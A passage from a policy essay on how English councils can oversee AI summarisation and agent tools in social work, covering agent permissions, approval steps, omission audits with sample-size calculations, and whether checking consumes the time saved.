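Finally, a flag may raise a family's priority but should never lower it. The lack of a flag is weak evidence of safety when the signs are subtle, so it shouldn't delay a visit. This rule is hard to follow because Owen has a fixed number of hours, and moving one family up pushes another down. To prevent long delays, a person should set a latest date for each family's next visit. Flags can bring that date forward, but no software can put it back. CELCIS's glossary similarly says that algorithms that help to prioritise referrals "must never replace professional judgement".

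Software that looks for omissions can help as an extra check. The method that Lin and colleagues tested on hospital summaries did better than one built entirely on language models, but it was trained on summaries that doctors wrote before such models were in wide use. A council that might want to copy it should keep a set of chronologies that caseworkers wrote without AI, because these will become harder to find every year.

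*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested a different approach, which does worse. It changed one fact in a source text and measured how much the summary depended on that fact. The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary covered the fact and the other omitted it. After allowing for the effect of rewording the source, the method's AUC was between 0.59 and 0.62, where guessing would score 0.5. A supplier's claim that its tool "checks itself for omissions" therefore needs test results to support it.

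### Limits for agents

An agent should only be able to read the case record unless the council decides otherwise. This limit has to be in the agent's access rights, because the model may misread an instruction such as "do not send letters" but can't send them from an account without permission to do so.

An AI tool should need a named person's approval to file a document, send anything outside the team, change a date, or close a task or case. That person should see the full text and the recipient, and should approve one action at a time, because a button that approves twelve together would make the approval a formality.

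The agent should also keep a log that a caseworker can read without technical help. It would list what the agent searched for, which documents it opened and which it skipped. It would also have to mark failed searches as failures, so that Owen doesn't mistake a crashed police database for "no police contact". The log belongs with the case record because a court may ask about it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mention another case, *Abbott v MOD*, in which the court gave no weight to expert evidence based on an AI tool's output, because it was impossible to understand how the tool had reached its results. A log would show what material the model had to work with, though not how it reasoned.

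None of this protects a family the agent never mentions. Suppose the agent keeps putting the same five of Owen's fifteen families on his list. If he also opens the files of two of the other ten each week, in rotation, he will see all ten within five weeks. Choosing two at random each week is less safe, because each of the ten would have a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of being missed for all five weeks. His manager should occasionally open one of these ten files too.

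All these limits are based on reasoning about how agents fail. They would make an agent slower and less impressive than one in a supplier's demonstration. A council could relax them for a particular task once its own trials showed that the approvals never changed anything, starting with tasks where mistakes are easy to reverse.

### What the employer has to provide

Caseworkers need time for this oversight. Parker argues that the time social workers save with transcription tools should be protected so that they can review the output. In practice, managers have to include checking in the workload calculation, just as they include travel. If a manager counts an assessment as an hour and a half because the tool is fast, Ruth will have to spend 45 minutes of her evening comparing it with the transcript. Some of Lacey's contributors worried that pressure for savings would speed up adoption before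 anyone had thought through the legal and practical consequences.

Before buying a tool, the council should test it on its own records. Legal 500's *Part 3* (2026), an article for developers of health care AI, supports this. It explains principles from Ontario's privacy and human rights commissions that separate validity, whether a system does its job, from reliability, whether it does so consistently in real use. It also advises developers to keep detailed test records that they can share with customers. A council should ask for these records, but a supplier's tests can't show how the tool handles local handwriting, abbreviations and forms.

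A council could test the tool on 50 old files. Two experienced caseworkers would read each file and agree on the critical information, including subtle facts such as a grandmother's shifts. The tool would then summarise the files, and someone would count the critical facts missing from the summaries. At an hour and a half per file, the two readers would need 150 hours in total. Repeating the test would take just over eight hours, at ten minutes to compare each new summary with the agreed list, so the council could run it whenever the supplier changes the model or someone rewrites the prompt. The contract should require notice of such changes, and the supplier shouldn't see the test files, because it could tune the product to them.

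Short tests like this seem to suit suppliers too. Several told Lacey that they discourage long, loosely defined pilots with no measure of success. Councils may soon have a standard template for assessing any AI tool. MHCLG Digital's *From engagement to delivery supporting responsible AI adoption in councils* (2026), a post from England's local government ministry, announced funding for it. The post mentions data protection and equality requirements, so a council may have to add its own section on missed information.

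A council also needs somewhere for managers to send the inaccuracies that caseworkers report to them. A useful report would give the type of error, how someone found it and whether it had reached the file. If a caseworker fears that reporting an omission will count against her, she may correct the draft and tell nobody. Reports can't measure the error rate, but they can reveal a new kind of mistake within days. Other councils using the same product would want to know about it, but Lacey's contributors found that routes for sharing such problems were inconsistent. According to Eichler, the Ada Lovelace Institute wants the government to require transparency reporting and to set up a What Works Centre for AI in public services, which could collect this evidence.

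Supervision also has to change. Practitioners and managers at meetings run by Social Finance concluded that councils must rethink quality assurance because AI is now "in the loop" too. A manager who reads only the finished note can't tell whether it is complete. Once a month she could compare one of Ruth's notes with the recording, then ask Ruth what she added or removed and why. Students and new staff should write some notes unaided. Banning the tools for them altogether might backfire, since Lacey's contributors thought withholding AI could lead people to use it without supervision. Social Finance's meetings also produced a training framework with five suggested sessions, but nobody has yet published evidence that it improves checking.

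Clients need a way to correct the record while the evidence still exists. If a council deletes recordings after 30 days, it could send clients the note within ten days and keep the recording of any conversation they dispute. This is simplest in adult services. Joanne shouldn't automatically get a note containing what Callum said about Dean, because Dean might read it. Ruth could send her only the part that records Joanne's own words. Joanne could then have pointed out in January that it was her mother who thought Dean was drinking again.

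### How many files would an audit have to read?

Testing a tool on 50 files before buying it will expose a bad one, but it can't show that serious omissions are rare. The council has to audit the tool in use to find out whether they are. In the audit, people read complete files, write down the critical information and then check whether the AI summaries contain it.

Suppose they read 300 randomly chosen files and find no summary that misses a critical fact. The true share of files with a miss could still be above zero. The standard approach is to find the rate, p, at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

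(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The council can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of files audited. If the council has 5,000 files, up to about 50 could have summaries that miss something critical, even if the audit found no such summaries.

If the readers find a single miss, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, or nearly 80 files. The calculation also assumes that readers notice every missing fact. If they notice only half of the files with a miss, an audit that finds no misses is consistent with a rate of 2%, or 100 files. Readers could realistically overlook that many, because the two clinicians who judged omissions for Lin and colleagues agreed on only about half of them.

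The average Canadian file would take about an hour and a half to read, so 300 files would take 450 hours. Comparing each file with its summary, at ten minutes a file, would add 50 hours. The total of 500 hours is about three months' full-time work for one person, and a second reader would double it. Long files and attached reports would add more.

A council could start by auditing 30 files, which would take about 50 hours. If the summaries missed critical information as often as the medical recording tools in Fox and colleagues' study (15.4%), the chance of finding nothing wrong in 30 files would be less than 1%. A poor tool would fail at this stage, so the council would do the full audit only for a tool that passed.

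In a random sample, most of the files read will belong to families for whom an omission would do little harm. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 files are high-risk because the council expects to decide on removal, return home, case closure or liberty this year. The table shows how many files in each group could still have an omission after an audit of 300 files finds none.

| Sample | High-risk files read | High-risk files that could have a miss | Other files read | Other files that could have a miss |
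|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 | 49 of 1,000 | 240 | 50 of 4,000 |
| Weighted towards high risk | 200 | 15 of 1,000 | 100 | 118 of 4,000 |

The weighted sample leaves much less uncertainty about the 1,000 files where a miss could be disastrous, but more about the other 4,000. It should still include some ordinary cases, since a family may look ordinary only because the software missed something.

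This audit can't find information that never reached the file, so the council also needs to compare a separate sample of visit recordings with the notes. Playing 100 recordings of 35-minute visits would take about 60 hours, not counting the comparison.

### Does this use up the time saved?

Councils buy these tools to save time, but the figures suggest that for some tools the checking will use up all the time saved. Suppose the council's 5,000 clients each have one assessment a year. After the transcript check, the tool saves 105 minutes per assessment on Swindon's figures, or 8,750 hours a year. If it only halves a two-hour write-up, it saves 15 minutes per assessment, or 1,250 hours a year. The council then has to spend an hour and a half reading the source before each of 1,000 serious decisions, which takes 1,500 hours.

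If caseworkers list the critical information before opening the summary, 200 of those files can also serve as the high-risk part of the audit. The audit would then require reading only 100 other files (150 hours) and making 300 comparisons (50 hours).

| Hours a year | Swindon's figures | Tool that halves a two-hour write-up |
|---|---|---|
| Saved on assessments after the transcript check | 8,750 | 1,250 |
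| Reading before serious decisions | −1,500 | −1,500 |
| Extra work for the audit | −200 | −200 |
| Left over | 7,050 | −450 |

On Swindon's figures, the council keeps about 80% of the saving, but with the more modest tool it loses 450 hours a year. The table combines assessment times from English adult care with file lengths from Canadian child protection, and it leaves out supervision, the recordings audit and any time the tool saves on ordinary visit notes. It is still good enough to show that the result depends mostly on how much time the tool saves, which few councils have measured well.

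It is also unfair to count all the reading time against the AI, because someone deciding whether a child can go home ought to read the file whatever software the council uses. If caseworkers already do so for half of these decisions, only 750 of the 1,500 hours are new, and even the modest tool saves 300 hours overall. If they hardly ever do, the arrangement does take more time, but that time goes to reading they should have been doing before the council bought the tool.

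A council that can't afford the checks could use the tool only for reminders, routine letters and first drafts of visit notes, and keep summaries out of decisions to end a plan or close a case. This would save less time but need a much smaller audit. It would be dishonest for the council to report Swindon's 63% to its councillors without including the hours it would take to find the health visitor's letter.
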